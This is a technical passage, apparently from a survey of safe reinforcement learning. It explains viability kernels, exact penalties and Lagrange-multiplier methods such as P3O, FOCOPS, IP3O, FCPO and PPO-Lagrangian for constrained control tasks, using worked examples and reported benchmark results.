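Enforcing a ban requires avoiding states from which failure is inevitable, as well as actions that lead straight to failure. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres no action can prevent a crash. A rule that looks only a tenth of a second ahead would let the car continue at full speed until the wall was about two metres away.

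The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the states in which the wall is further away than the stopping distance. Every state in the kernel has at least one action that keeps the agent inside. If the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that leaves the kernel is certain to fail. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses this braking problem to show that a method that limits only the average cost does poorly at identifying which states are safe.

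An agent that knew the kernel could discard every action that leaves it. This would give an ordinary MDP with fewer actions in some states, so one deterministic policy would be best from every starting state in the kernel. In a CMDP with a positive limit, the best policy may need to be random and may depend on the starting state. But finding the kernel requires a model of the dynamics and, for a robot with many joints, a great deal of computation.

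### A finite penalty for failure

Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that the agent does not need to know the kernel. They subtract κ from the reward when the agent enters a failure state, which also ends the episode, so failing at step T lowers the return by κγ^T. Since the limit d is zero and costs cannot be negative, max(0, J_c − d) equals J_c. The exact penalty and the Lagrangian then become the same objective, J_r − κJ_c, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

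Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The state and action together determine the next state.
- Rewards are bounded, and the penalised problem has an optimal policy.
- Every episode starts in the viability kernel.
- Outside the kernel, the agent fails within at most T_f steps, whatever it does.

There is then a finite threshold κ* such that, for every κ > κ*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and earn as much reward as any safe policy can. The threshold is

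κ* = γ^(−T_f) × [ R_out (1 − γ^(T_f+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ].

R_out is the largest reward available outside the kernel. R_leave is the largest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the smallest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest return over all starting states in the kernel.

The proof compares any policy that fails from a state in the kernel with a second policy that copies it until the last moment before it leaves the kernel, then switches to safe behaviour. Both earn the same reward up to that point. After that, the second policy can earn at least R_stay + γV_min, which does not depend on κ. The failing policy earns at most R_leave plus γ times the best value outside the kernel. Every trajectory outside the kernel fails within T_f steps, so that value is at most R_out(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1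 − γ) − κγ^(T_f), which falls without limit as κ rises. Once κ exceeds κ*, the second policy always earns more, so no failing policy can be optimal. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so the best of them is the constrained optimum. Raising κ further lowers only the scores of policies that fail.

The published formula can give too low a bound when R_out is negative, because an agent that fails early avoids some of the negative reward. Setting R_out to zero in that case corrects the bound.

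The assumption about T_f excludes some common models. In a smooth model of a falling pole, the pole can take arbitrarily long to fall if it is only just past the point of recovery, so no single T_f covers every state. A deterministic model with finitely many states always has a valid T_f.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 but makes failure inevitable 20 steps later, and all other rewards are zero. The first of those steps takes the agent out of the kernel, so T_f is 19. Taking the reward is worth 1 − κγ^20, and refusing it is worth 0. The penalty must therefore exceed γ^(−20), which is what the formula gives:

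| Discount factor γ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,050,000 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.22 |

An agent that discounts future rewards heavily needs a very large penalty because a failure 20 steps away has little weight in its objective. It therefore helps to apply the penalty as early as possible. If a sensor could detect the coming failure ten steps sooner, the penalty needed at γ = 0.9 would fall from 8.2 to 2.9.

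A longer horizon can also raise the threshold. Suppose every step in the kernel has a reward of −1, and the agent can end the episode by failing at the next step. With γ = 0.9, staying safe forever gives a return of −10, so the agent does better by failing unless κ is above 10. With γ = 0.99, the return from staying safe is −100, and κ must be above 100.

Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When only resting at the target position earned a reward, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect it even when it could no longer avoid crashing or drifting out of range. A reward function that instead subtracted reward for high speed and for thrust required a penalty of 136.

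The paper also warns that penalties are ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk of failure. This is true of a fixed penalty for each failure, which leaves the same ties as in the two-action example, but an exact penalty on only the expected cost above a positive limit avoids these ties.

### Finite multipliers at a limit of zero

With a limit of zero, Slater's condition fails and gives no bound on λ*. But as an earlier section showed, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions still has a finite multiplier if some policy has zero cost. The smallest one is

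λ_min = max over deterministic π with J_c(π) > 0 of (J_r(π) − J_r(π*)) / J_c(π),

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to check deterministic policies because they are the corners of the set of occupancy measures. There are finitely many of them, so the maximum is finite. By the general exactness theorem, any κ above λ_min enforces the ban.

In the temptation example, the ratio is again γ^(−20). But this argument also extends the result to finite problems with random dynamics, for a given distribution of starting states. The penalty may have to be very large. In a one-step problem where a risky action earns 1 more than a safe one and fails with probability 1/10,000, κ must exceed 10,000.

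With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite threshold. For example, an agent might choose a speed v between 0 and 1, earn v and fail with probability v². The best speed is then above zero for every finite κ, for the same reason as in the earlier problem with two indistinguishable decisions and a limit of zero. The deterministic theorem avoids this because, in its setting, leaving the kernel makes failure certain within a fixed time.

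Another problem with a learned multiplier is that when d = 0, it can never come down after an accident raises it. The usual update adds a step size times J_c − d to λ, and with a limit of zero this amount is never negative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, 2022) tested CPO and two multiplier methods with a limit of zero on balancing a pole on a cart. All three methods failed to improve their policies and still incurred costs. The researchers' explanation is that a limit on a whole episode is easy to break when the episode has thousands of steps, and gives little information about which action was at fault.

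### Policies that never quite reach zero

A softmax policy can only approach a deterministic optimum, so its cost never reaches zero. Suppose the two-action example bans the fast action. The gradient shrinks along with p, so progress slows as p approaches zero. With κ = 2, exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 needs about 8,400 steps to bring p down to 0.001 and about 83,500 to reach 0.0001.

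Adding a bonus for randomness stops p from approaching zero at all. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the best probability of choosing fast is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((κ − 0.8)/α)).

For α = 0.1 and κ = 1.5, the probability of choosing the fast option is about 0.0009. An agent that faced the same choice 1,000 times would have about a 60% chance of choosing it at least once.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for finite problems with deterministic dynamics. With entropy regularisation, no finite penalty recovers the constrained solution exactly, but a large enough penalty comes as close to it as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained solution. A designer can therefore train with the entropy bonus, then deploy the policy that always takes the most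 likely action.

The bonus also has the benefit that the agent tends to avoid states with few safe actions, because a safe policy has less room to be random there. In a grid world with a cliff, a larger α kept the most likely path further from the edge, though the agent took longer to reach the goal. Experiments suggested that such paths withstand more noise in the agent's actions, but the paper does not prove it.

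### When some risk is unavoidable

If wind can always bring down a delivery drone in flight, no policy that flies has a failure probability of zero. The drone can obey a ban on failure only by staying on the ground, and a large enough κ will keep it there. If failure is possible even on the ground, no policy obeys the ban. In a finite problem, a very large κ then makes the agent minimise its discounted failure cost first and use reward only to break ties. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such cases and suggest a limit on risk instead, which requires the designer to decide how much risk to accept.

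*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the yes-or-no question of viability with a probability. Its method, RESPO, estimates φ(s), the probability that an agent starting from s ever enters an unsafe state. It defines φ(s) recursively as 1 if s is unsafe and otherwise as the average of φ over the next states. The objective weights the return from s by 1 − φ*(s), where φ*(s) is the value of φ(s) under the safest policy, and subtracts the cumulative cost weighted by φ*(s). The agent therefore shifts from pursuing reward to limiting the damage as failure becomes more likely.

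Minimising cumulative cost also encourages the agent to return to safety. An earlier method, *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), minimises the largest single violation in states where safety is impossible. The RESPO paper points out that an agent trained this way may keep committing smaller violations indefinitely.

### Networks and very large penalties

The theorem on safe value functions compares exact values, but a neural network only estimates them. In the temptation example with γ = 0.9 and κ = 10, refusing the temptation is better by only 0.22. If the two estimates are each off by 0.11 in opposite directions, that is enough to reverse the choice. Doubling κ raises the margin to 1.43, but a network that represents larger penalties may also make larger errors. Because the network shares parameters across states, a low value just outside the kernel can also distort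 the estimates just inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for policies that rely on such estimates.

Very large penalties also make exploration harder. Suppose an untrained agent fails in 5% of episodes and there is no discounting. With κ = 1,000, the penalty has a standard deviation of 218 per episode, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 takes about 47,500 episodes. With κ = 10, it takes about five. The agent may also learn that standing still is safe before it finds any reward elsewhere.

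Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate penalty could work well but was not enough alone. They trained a policy with a state-by-state exact penalty of κ = 5, then adjusted each action with up to 20 gradient steps to lower its predicted cost. On a walking task with a speed limit, the final policy incurred costs in 0.63% of steps, compared with 5.05% for the penalty alone. When they varied κ, results hardly changed once it was large enough, so a large penalty does not harm exploration in every task.

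### A multiplier for every state

An ordinary cost limit averages over starting states, so the agent can be dangerous from one of them if it is safe enough from the rest. A state-wise constraint requires v_c(s) ≤ d for each starting state s from which this is possible, where v_c(s) is the expected cumulative cost from s. Each state then has its own multiplier λ(s), and the objective is the average over starting states of

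v_r(s) − λ(s) (v_c(s) − d),

where v_r(s) is the expected return from s.

A state-wise constraint adds nothing to the ban when d is zero and every starting state is viable. It is stricter when d is positive, and it is also useful when some starting states are not viable, since a zero limit on the average would then be impossible to meet.

Ma and colleagues introduced a neural network that maps each state to its multiplier λ(s). They train it by gradient ascent, which raises λ(s) where v_c(s) is above d and lowers it where v_c(s) is below. By complementary slackness, if a state's multiplier is positive at the optimum, v_c(s) equals d there. In an infeasible state, v_c(s) exceeds d under every policy, so if each state's multiplier were stored separately, every update would raise λ(s) and it would grow without bound.

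As a useful side effect of this growth, the reward term hardly matters when λ(s) is very large, so the agent concentrates on reducing cost in that state. A large multiplier also warns that the state may be infeasible. Ma and colleagues treated values above 2 as infinite in their navigation tests. But the cut-off is a heuristic, and a multiplier may also be large because the policy has not yet learned to handle a difficult but feasible state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that the multiplier network should learn more slowly than the policy, so that it reflects which states the policy can make safe over the course of training.

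On a task where a robot presses buttons among obstacles, Ma and colleagues set a 10% limit on unsafe steps. Their method exceeded the limit in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for three methods that limit the average. Part of this gain came from greater caution overall, as the method averaged 6.4% unsafe steps and earned a return of 17.1, compared with 18.8 to 25.7 for the others. Ma and colleagues also report that training still tended to oscillate.

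### The augmented-Lagrangian multiplier network

Sharing one network among all the multipliers makes oscillation worse. Raising λ near an obstacle can also raise it in safe states nearby, and the network can forget a correct multiplier once the policy stops visiting that state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ALaM. It applies the augmented Lagrangian of the previous section state by state. The method uses that section's multiplier update as a target for each state,

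λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + 2β (v_c(s) − d)),

and trains the network to match these targets by regression. Gradient ascent only pushes the network's parameters in a direction that raises λ where there are violations, and the effect on other states is uncontrolled. Regression also penalises changes in states whose targets have not moved.

In practice, regression differs less from gradient ascent than this suggests. When no target is cut off at zero, the first regression step points in the same direction as gradient ascent, and only later steps towards the same target can correct the first step's side effects. The implementation takes five steps per update. Even so, a version of ALaM that used gradient ascent oscillated more and performed worse.

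Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the iterates approach is optimal. The proof requires exact optimisation in every round, a return that is concave in the policy, and a cost that is convex in the policy from every state. They acknowledge that the usual occupancy-measure argument does not readily extend to their setting. They also assume, without stating it, that an optimal multiplier exists. The theorem needs this as an explicit assumption because maximising v subject to v² ≤ 0, as in the speed example, meets the stated conditions but has no finite multiplier.

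The experiments covered eight simulated tasks with five runs each. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost among eight methods, and its training was much steadier than that of the original multiplier network. The combined scores are scaled within each task, so they rank the methods but don't measure how often the agents failed. Around obstacles, ALaM's learned multipliers rose with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The original network gave almost every position a high multiplier at high speed.

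These tests did not completely ban unsafe steps. They used a limit of 0.1 on v_c(s) instead of 0 to avoid overly cautious policies. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this limit permits a 10% chance of one violation in the near future, but it allows the multipliers to fall again when the agent is safe.

### Safe at the optimum, unsafe in training

None of these results makes training safe. A penalty affects the agent only after a failure appears in its data, and an agent with no model, prior data or safe backup policy can identify states from which failure is unavoidable only by failing from them. Multiplier methods add the risk that λ is too low during training, even if it eventually converges. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that such methods may be unsuitable when safety during training is crucial. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning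 by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that policies often break the limit partway through training.

A policy can incur costs far more often during training than at the end of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circular path without leaving a permitted area. Their best final policy incurred costs in 0.17% of steps, but the rate over the whole of training was 5.36%. With the multiplier network of Ma and colleagues, the rate over training was 11.92%.

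## Penalised policy updates with neural networks

Penalised Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) applies an exact penalty to surrogates, which are estimates of a new policy's reward and cost based on the current policy's data. CPO uses the same kind of estimates.

### Surrogates and clipping

The surrogates start from an exact identity. If A_r is the reward advantage under the current policy π_k, then for any new policy π

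J_r(π) − J_r(π_k) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × E[ A_r(s, a) ],

where the average runs over the states and actions of the new policy. The same identity links J_c to the cost advantage A_c. A surrogate uses the states that π_k visited instead, and corrects for the change in actions with the importance ratio

z(s, a) = π(a|s) / π_k(a|s),

so an action that π takes twice as often as π_k counts double. With E_k for the average over the batch from π_k, the surrogates are

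reward gain: E_k[ z A_r ]
violation: E_k[ z A_c ] + (1 − γ)(J_c(π_k) − d).

Both carry the same factor 1 − γ, so a penalty coefficient κ is still a price per unit of cost.

In the two-action example, suppose π_k chooses fast with probability 0.5. The fast action has a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and the slow action has advantages of −0.4 and −0.5. The reward and cost surrogates are then 0.8p − 0.4 and p − 0.3. Both are exact because episodes last one step, so the new policy cannot change which states the agent visits.

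In longer tasks, the surrogates are accurate only near π_k, so PPO limits the policy change by clipping the ratio z to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, usually with ε = 0.2. For reward, it uses the smaller of zA_r and clip(z)A_r. In the example, this surrogate stops rising at p = 0.6, so the agent gains nothing by raising p further in one update. The cost surrogate must instead be the larger of zA_c and clip(z)A_c, so that the predicted cost stops falling at p = 0.4 but keeps rising above p = 0.6. If the smaller value were used, the predicted cost would level off at p = 0.6, and the agent could incur more cost without increasing the predicted penalty.

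### The P3O update

Zhang, Shen and colleagues subtract the clipped violation from the clipped reward gain. P3O maximises

E_k[ min(z A_r, clip(z) A_r) ] − κ max(0, E_k[ max(z A_c, clip(z) A_c) ] + (1 − γ)(J_c(π_k) − d)),

with one penalty term for each cost limit. The gradient follows A_r while the predicted violation is negative and, apart from clipping, A_r − κA_c while it is positive. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

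1. Run π_k and store its trajectories. On the AntCircle task a batch holds 30 episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. Estimate the reward and cost advantages and the average cost J_c(π_k).
3. Take gradient steps on the objective, and stop early if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_k leaves the trust region.
4. Fit the value networks, which supply the advantage estimates, to the observed returns and costs.

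With κ = 20 and exact averages, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 in the two-action example first moves to 0.4, where clipping stops it. The second update takes it to 0.28, slightly too far, because clipping the fast action's ratio makes the predicted cost too high. The third brings it to 0.30, where it stays. In this example, clipping therefore makes a single update inexact but does not change the final policy.

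During the third step, the algorithm multiplies κ by a fixed factor greater than 1 after every gradient step, up to a cap. With a factor of 1.02, for instance, κ goes from 1 to 20 in 152 gradient steps. The increase does not depend on whether the policy is breaking the limit, and κ never decreases. Once κ reaches the cap, the penalty coefficient stays constant.

In their experiments, Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead fixed κ at 20 and rescaled the advantages to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The two-action example shows why one value can work for several tasks. Its reward advantages are 0.8 times its cost advantages, so rescaling makes them equal and the threshold for κ becomes 1. If every reward were 1,000 times larger, λ* would be 800, but the rescaled threshold would still be 1. Tasks with more states have other thresholds, but rescaling still removes the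 effect of units.

### The error bound

The surrogates average over the old policy's states, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues bound the resulting error in the penalised objective, before clipping, by

(1 + κm) × γ √(2δ) ε_A / (1 − γ).

Here m is the number of cost limits, δ is the average divergence between the two policies, and ε_A is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The error bound is of order κm√δ. This is a reason to avoid a very large κ, since the objective multiplies any error in the predicted cost by κ. It is also a reason to limit δ with a trust region, although halving the bound requires cutting δ to a quarter.

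The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, κ = 20, one constraint and the δ of 0.01 from the experiments, it is 294 ε_A. But each surrogate is an average of quantities no larger than ε_A, so changing the states can alter it by at most 2ε_A, and the total error cannot exceed 42 ε_A. The bound is tighter than that simpler limit only when δ is below about 0.0002.

### What the exactness theorem covers

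P3O's theorem states that the constrained and penalised versions of an update have the same solutions. As shown in an earlier section, this requires κ to be strictly greater than the largest multiplier.

The paper's constrained problem averages over the states visited by the new policy. By the identity above, this problem is equivalent to the full CMDP, so one update would solve it. The algorithm has only states from the old policy, however, so it poses a different problem at each update. For that problem, the theorem covers one update at a time and does not establish whether a sequence of updates reaches the CMDP's optimum.

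The proof also needs the constrained solution to maximise the Lagrangian of that problem over all parameters. The paper infers this from the KKT conditions, which are only local for a neural network. The assumption is safer if the policy can set every action probability separately. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) shows that both surrogates are linear in the action probabilities once the states are fixed, and that the trust region is convex. Milosevic and colleagues rely on the same structure for their update. This structure does not carry over to a network that shares parameters across states.

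The multiplier in the theorem is that of the constrained update, and it can be much larger than the λ* of the CMDP. Suppose the trust region is a ball of radius R, and the reward and cost gradients are perpendicular and of length 1. If returning to the cost limit takes a step of 0.9R, the update's multiplier is about 2. If it takes 0.999R, the multiplier is about 22, because almost the whole step must reduce cost. A coefficient of 20 is then too small for the penalty to be exact, though it leaves only about 0.00025R of the violation uncorrected. If no step within the trust region reaches the limit, the constrained update has no solution, but the penalised update still has one, so P3O needs no separate recovery procedure.

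*PPO-EAL* (2026), which combines clipped surrogates with an augmented Lagrangian, argues that penalty methods such as P3O need very large or infinite coefficients to make the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. This is true of quadratic penalties but not of the penalty P3O uses.

### P3O's results

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO with a learned multiplier, and FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross had introduced. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

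| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO with learned multiplier | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

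P3O had the highest reward on both tasks. On AntCircle its interval overlaps with that of FOCOPS, whose cost was almost a third below the limit, so part of the difference in reward may come from how close each method's cost was to the limit. On PointGather, P3O's mean cost was just above the limit, but the excess was much smaller than the uncertainty. The reward in that task falls by 1 for every bomb the agent collects, so even an agent without a cost limit has an incentive to avoid bombs.

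A navigation task had separate limits for two kinds of obstacle. When the objective included a penalty for only one limit, the agent met that limit and broke the other. With penalties for both, it met both limits by the end of training.

### Where noise moves the policy

As an earlier section showed, a noisy cost estimate moves the policy off the limit, and a short calculation gives the distance. Suppose the true violation is g, and the estimate adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The penalty is then active in a fraction Φ(g/s) of batches, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the average price of cost is κΦ(g/s). If the agent takes small steps, the policy settles where this average price equals λ*:

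g = s Φ⁻¹(λ*/κ).

| κ | Batches with an active penalty | Where the policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 λ* | 80% | 0.84s above the limit |
| 2 λ* | 50% | on the limit |
| 4 λ* | 25% | 0.67s below |
| 10 λ* | 10% | 1.28s below |
| 25 λ* | 4% | 1.75s below |

Because the cost estimates are noisy, the penalty averaged over batches is a smooth function of the true cost, without the kink that would make it exact. The policy therefore settles at the cost limit only when κ is exactly twice λ*. With a smaller κ, its cost stays above the limit, even when the penalty is exact in theory, and with a larger κ it gives up reward.

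For example, if episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, then s is about 3.7 for a batch of 30 episodes. With λ* = 1 and κ = 20, the policy settles about 6 units below the limit. P3O's average cost on AntCircle was also below the limit, by 3.8, but the uncertainty of ±7.5 is too large to confirm the calculation.

The bias is different when steps are large. If the agent solves each penalised update completely, and the optimum lies at the limit, it picks a policy whose estimated violation is zero. The true violation is then the estimation noise with its sign reversed. It averages zero for any κ above the threshold, but half of the policies exceed the limit. P3O takes many gradient steps per batch inside a trust region, so its bias probably lies between these two cases.

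### FOCOPS: solve first, then project

FOCOPS keeps a Lagrange multiplier in place of the penalty, but it also needs only gradients. It starts from CPO's update problem and asks what the solution would be if the policy could be any table of action probabilities. For a price λ and a temperature τ, the Lagrangian separates into one small problem per state: maximise the average of A_r − λA_c, minus τ times the divergence from π_k. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal policy

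π̂(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) × exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ ).

Actions with a high priced advantage gain probability, and a lower temperature makes the change larger. In general no setting of the network reproduces π̂ exactly. Zhang, Vuong and Ross therefore project it onto the network by minimising the average divergence of π_θ from π̂. Each gradient step moves θ in the direction

(1/τ) E_k[ ∇z × (A_r − λA_c) ] − ∇(average divergence of π_θ from π_k).

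The first part of the gradient is the policy gradient for the reward advantage minus the cost advantage times its Lagrange multiplier. The rest pulls the policy back towards π_k, which serves the same purpose as clipping in P3O. The algorithm also ignores states where the policy has already moved too far from π_k, and ends the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

Finding the exact λ and τ for every update would require summing or integrating over all actions in every state. FOCOPS instead keeps τ fixed, at 1.5 in the main experiments, and adjusts λ by one small step per batch, raising it if the cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below.

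In the two-action example, the ideal update adds (0.8 − λ)/τ to θ, whatever the current policy. With τ = 1.5, the update moves p from 0.5 to 0.63 if λ = 0 and to 0.31 if λ = 2. At λ = 0.8 it leaves p unchanged, whatever its value, so with these approximations only changes in λ can bring the policy to the limit.

If π_k meets the limit, the ideal policy has the same worst-case cost bound as CPO's exact update. The bound does not cover the projected policy that the agent runs.

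In tests with ten random seeds on six simulated robots with speed limits, FOCOPS earned the highest reward on five of the robots. On Ant it earned 1,830, compared with 1,406 for CPO, and both stayed within the limit. The average cost of FOCOPS exceeded the limit on two robots, by 0.2% and 3%. Its results hardly depended on the cap on λ. Removing the cap lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, while changing the temperature lowered it by an average of 7.4%.

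FOCOPS has done worse at navigation. In *CSPO*'s tests, its average cost was about 31 on both PointGoal and CarGoal, above the limit of 25, and it earned less reward than either CPO or PPO with a learned multiplier.

### IP3O: a penalty that starts below the limit

P3O's penalty has no effect until the predicted cost passes the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this abrupt switch makes training unstable. Their method, IP3O, replaces max(0, x) with a function called CELU, which equals x above zero and

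α (e^(x/α) − 1)

below it. The price of cost is κ at and above the limit, as in P3O. Below the limit it is κe^(g/α), which fades as the policy becomes safer. There is no kink, and the policy also earns a small bonus for staying below the limit.

The price equals λ* when

g = −α ln(κ/λ*),

so for every κ above λ* the optimum lies inside the limit. With α = 0.05 in the two-action example, the agent settles at p = 0.25 if κ = 2 and at p = 0.14 if κ = 20. On a benchmark with a limit of 25, the margin can be modest. For λ* = 1, κ = 20 and α = 0.5, it is 1.5 units of cost.

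The paper nevertheless has a theorem that IP3O's objective and the constrained update have the same solutions for any κ of at least λ*. The proof requires κ × CELU(x) to be at least λ*x for negative x. This holds when κ equals λ*, but for every larger κ it fails when the cost is just below the limit. Hazra and colleagues note in the supplement that the policy keeps reducing its cost below the limit and that this restricts the reward it can reach.

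The margin is a drawback, but the objective is well behaved near its optimum. The penalty's slope there changes by λ*/α per unit of cost, whatever the value of κ, and doubling κ moves the optimum by only 0.69α. An overly large κ therefore does less damage than an overly large coefficient in a quadratic penalty.

Hazra and colleagues set κ = 20 and used a different α for each of three task groups. IP3O had the lowest total violation on robots with speed limits (α = 0.5) and on circling and reaching tasks (α = 1). On navigation tasks (α = 0.1), its violation was slightly above the lowest. On two of the robots, reducing α to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. When λ* = 1, the margin at α = 0.1 is only 0.3 units of cost. Each batch held 5,000 steps, or five episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps, so noise in the cost estimate could easily exceed that margin.

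### C3PO: a margin that shrinks

Milosevic and colleagues also keep the policy away from the limit during training, but without a permanent margin. In each update, their method, C3PO, applies P3O's penalty to any predicted cost increase beyond a fraction w of the remaining budget. With w = 0.5 in the two-action example, and ignoring clipping, a policy that starts near p = 0 moves to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625, halving the gap to 0.3 each time. Above the limit, the penalty is the same as P3O's, and with w = 1 the two methods are identical throughout.

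The network approaches the limit slowly because it can get stuck at a poor local optimum there if it arrives early. Milosevic and colleagues report better reward and tighter control of cost than with existing on-policy methods.

### FCPO: the penalty coefficient as a cap

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FCPO, which starts from the same exact penalty as P3O but optimises it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). FCPO introduces a slack variable ξ, requires the predicted violation plus ξ to be zero, and penalises negative values of ξ with coefficient κ. ADMM adds a multiplier λ and a quadratic term with coefficient β for this equality constraint. Each round updates the policy, then ξ, then λ.

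The update of ξ has a simple solution. Substituting it into the update of λ gives

λ ← min( κ, max(0, λ + 2βĝ) ),

where ĝ is the predicted violation after the policy step. This is the augmented Lagrangian's multiplier update with a cap at κ. As long as the multiplier stays below the cap, κ has no influence on training.

The sensitivity test fits this. When Sun and colleagues raised κ from 5 to 40, the best and worst rewards differed by less than 2% on six of eight tasks and by 7% to 9% on the other two, which both involve navigating to a goal.

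Sun and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough κ, the penalised objective never gets worse between updates and that a policy that meets the limit continues to meet it. The proof applies to an update that subtracts a worst-case allowance for the surrogates' errors. Because that allowance would make the steps very small, the practical algorithm replaces it with a trust region, enforced through clipping, and the guarantee no longer applies.

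In the main comparison, which set a cost limit of 25, FCPO met the limit on six of eight tasks and earned the highest reward on all six. Its largest lead was on a swimming robot, where it earned 147 and no other method earned more than 45. On the two goal tasks it exceeded the limit, with average costs of 30 and 31. P3O earned almost no reward on the goal tasks and had an average cost of 286 on a simulated humanoid. The rows for P3O and CPO on the CarCircle task are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

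These figures come from policies trained with one random seed and tested with ten others, so their spread does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The tests also removed the randomness from the policies' actions, which changes both reward and cost. On the humanoid, FCPO's cost was about 24 in the sensitivity test and 5.9 in the main comparison. On PointCircle, its reward was about 48 in the sensitivity test and 96 in the main comparison.

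## How the multiplier is updated and tuned

The optimal multiplier λ* is unknown before training, so most algorithms learn it along with the policy. The usual update takes one line of code, but the multiplier and the policy react to each other with a delay, so the cost can oscillate around the limit throughout training.

### The basic rule and PPO-Lagrangian

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the violation g and sets

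λ ← max(0, λ + ηg),

where η is a step size. Researchers call this dual ascent, because textbooks usually minimise the objective and then climb the dual function. With reward maximised, the same step descends D(λ). An exact dual step would first train the policy to optimality for the current λ. In practice, the policy takes a few gradient steps between multiplier updates, so g comes from a policy that is still adjusting to earlier prices.

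PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with PPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy π_k and record the average cost per episode.
2. Update λ with the rule above.
3. Estimate the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c, using a separate value network for each.
4. Take several PPO steps on the combined advantage (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), then fit the value networks to the new data.

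In the two-action example, at p = 0.5, the fast action has a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, its combined advantage is 0.15/1.5 = 0.1, so the update makes the action more likely. With λ = 2, its combined advantage is −0.6/3 = −0.2, so the update makes the action less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large multiplier from producing huge parameter changes, because the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to 1. The best policy for a given λ stays the same. At λ = 100, however, reward has a weight of only about 1%, and the agent almost stops learning its task.

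Implementations differ in where they clip the importance ratio. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe library, clips it in the reward term but not in the cost term. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel clip it in both. They use separate value networks for reward and cost because a single network trained to predict r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

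### The 2019 comparison with CPO

The Safety Gym study of 2019 established PPO-Lagrangian as a standard baseline. CPO, which had looked better in its own paper, recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian carries its multiplier over from one update to the next. In the study, CPO earned more reward but removed less than half of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, while PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of it. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO" and said that this overturned an earlier result.

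One plausible reason is that the multiplier λ in PPO-Lagrangian accumulates measured cost, so it keeps rising while the policy exceeds its limit, whatever the cause. CPO relies on local estimates of how cost will change, and it has no similar way to correct a persistent error in those estimates.

Ray and colleagues also measured the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They wanted to measure the harm an agent does while it learns, which the final policy's cost does not show. They acknowledged that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Such swings turned out to be a common problem with PPO-Lagrangian.

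### Why price and policy circle each other

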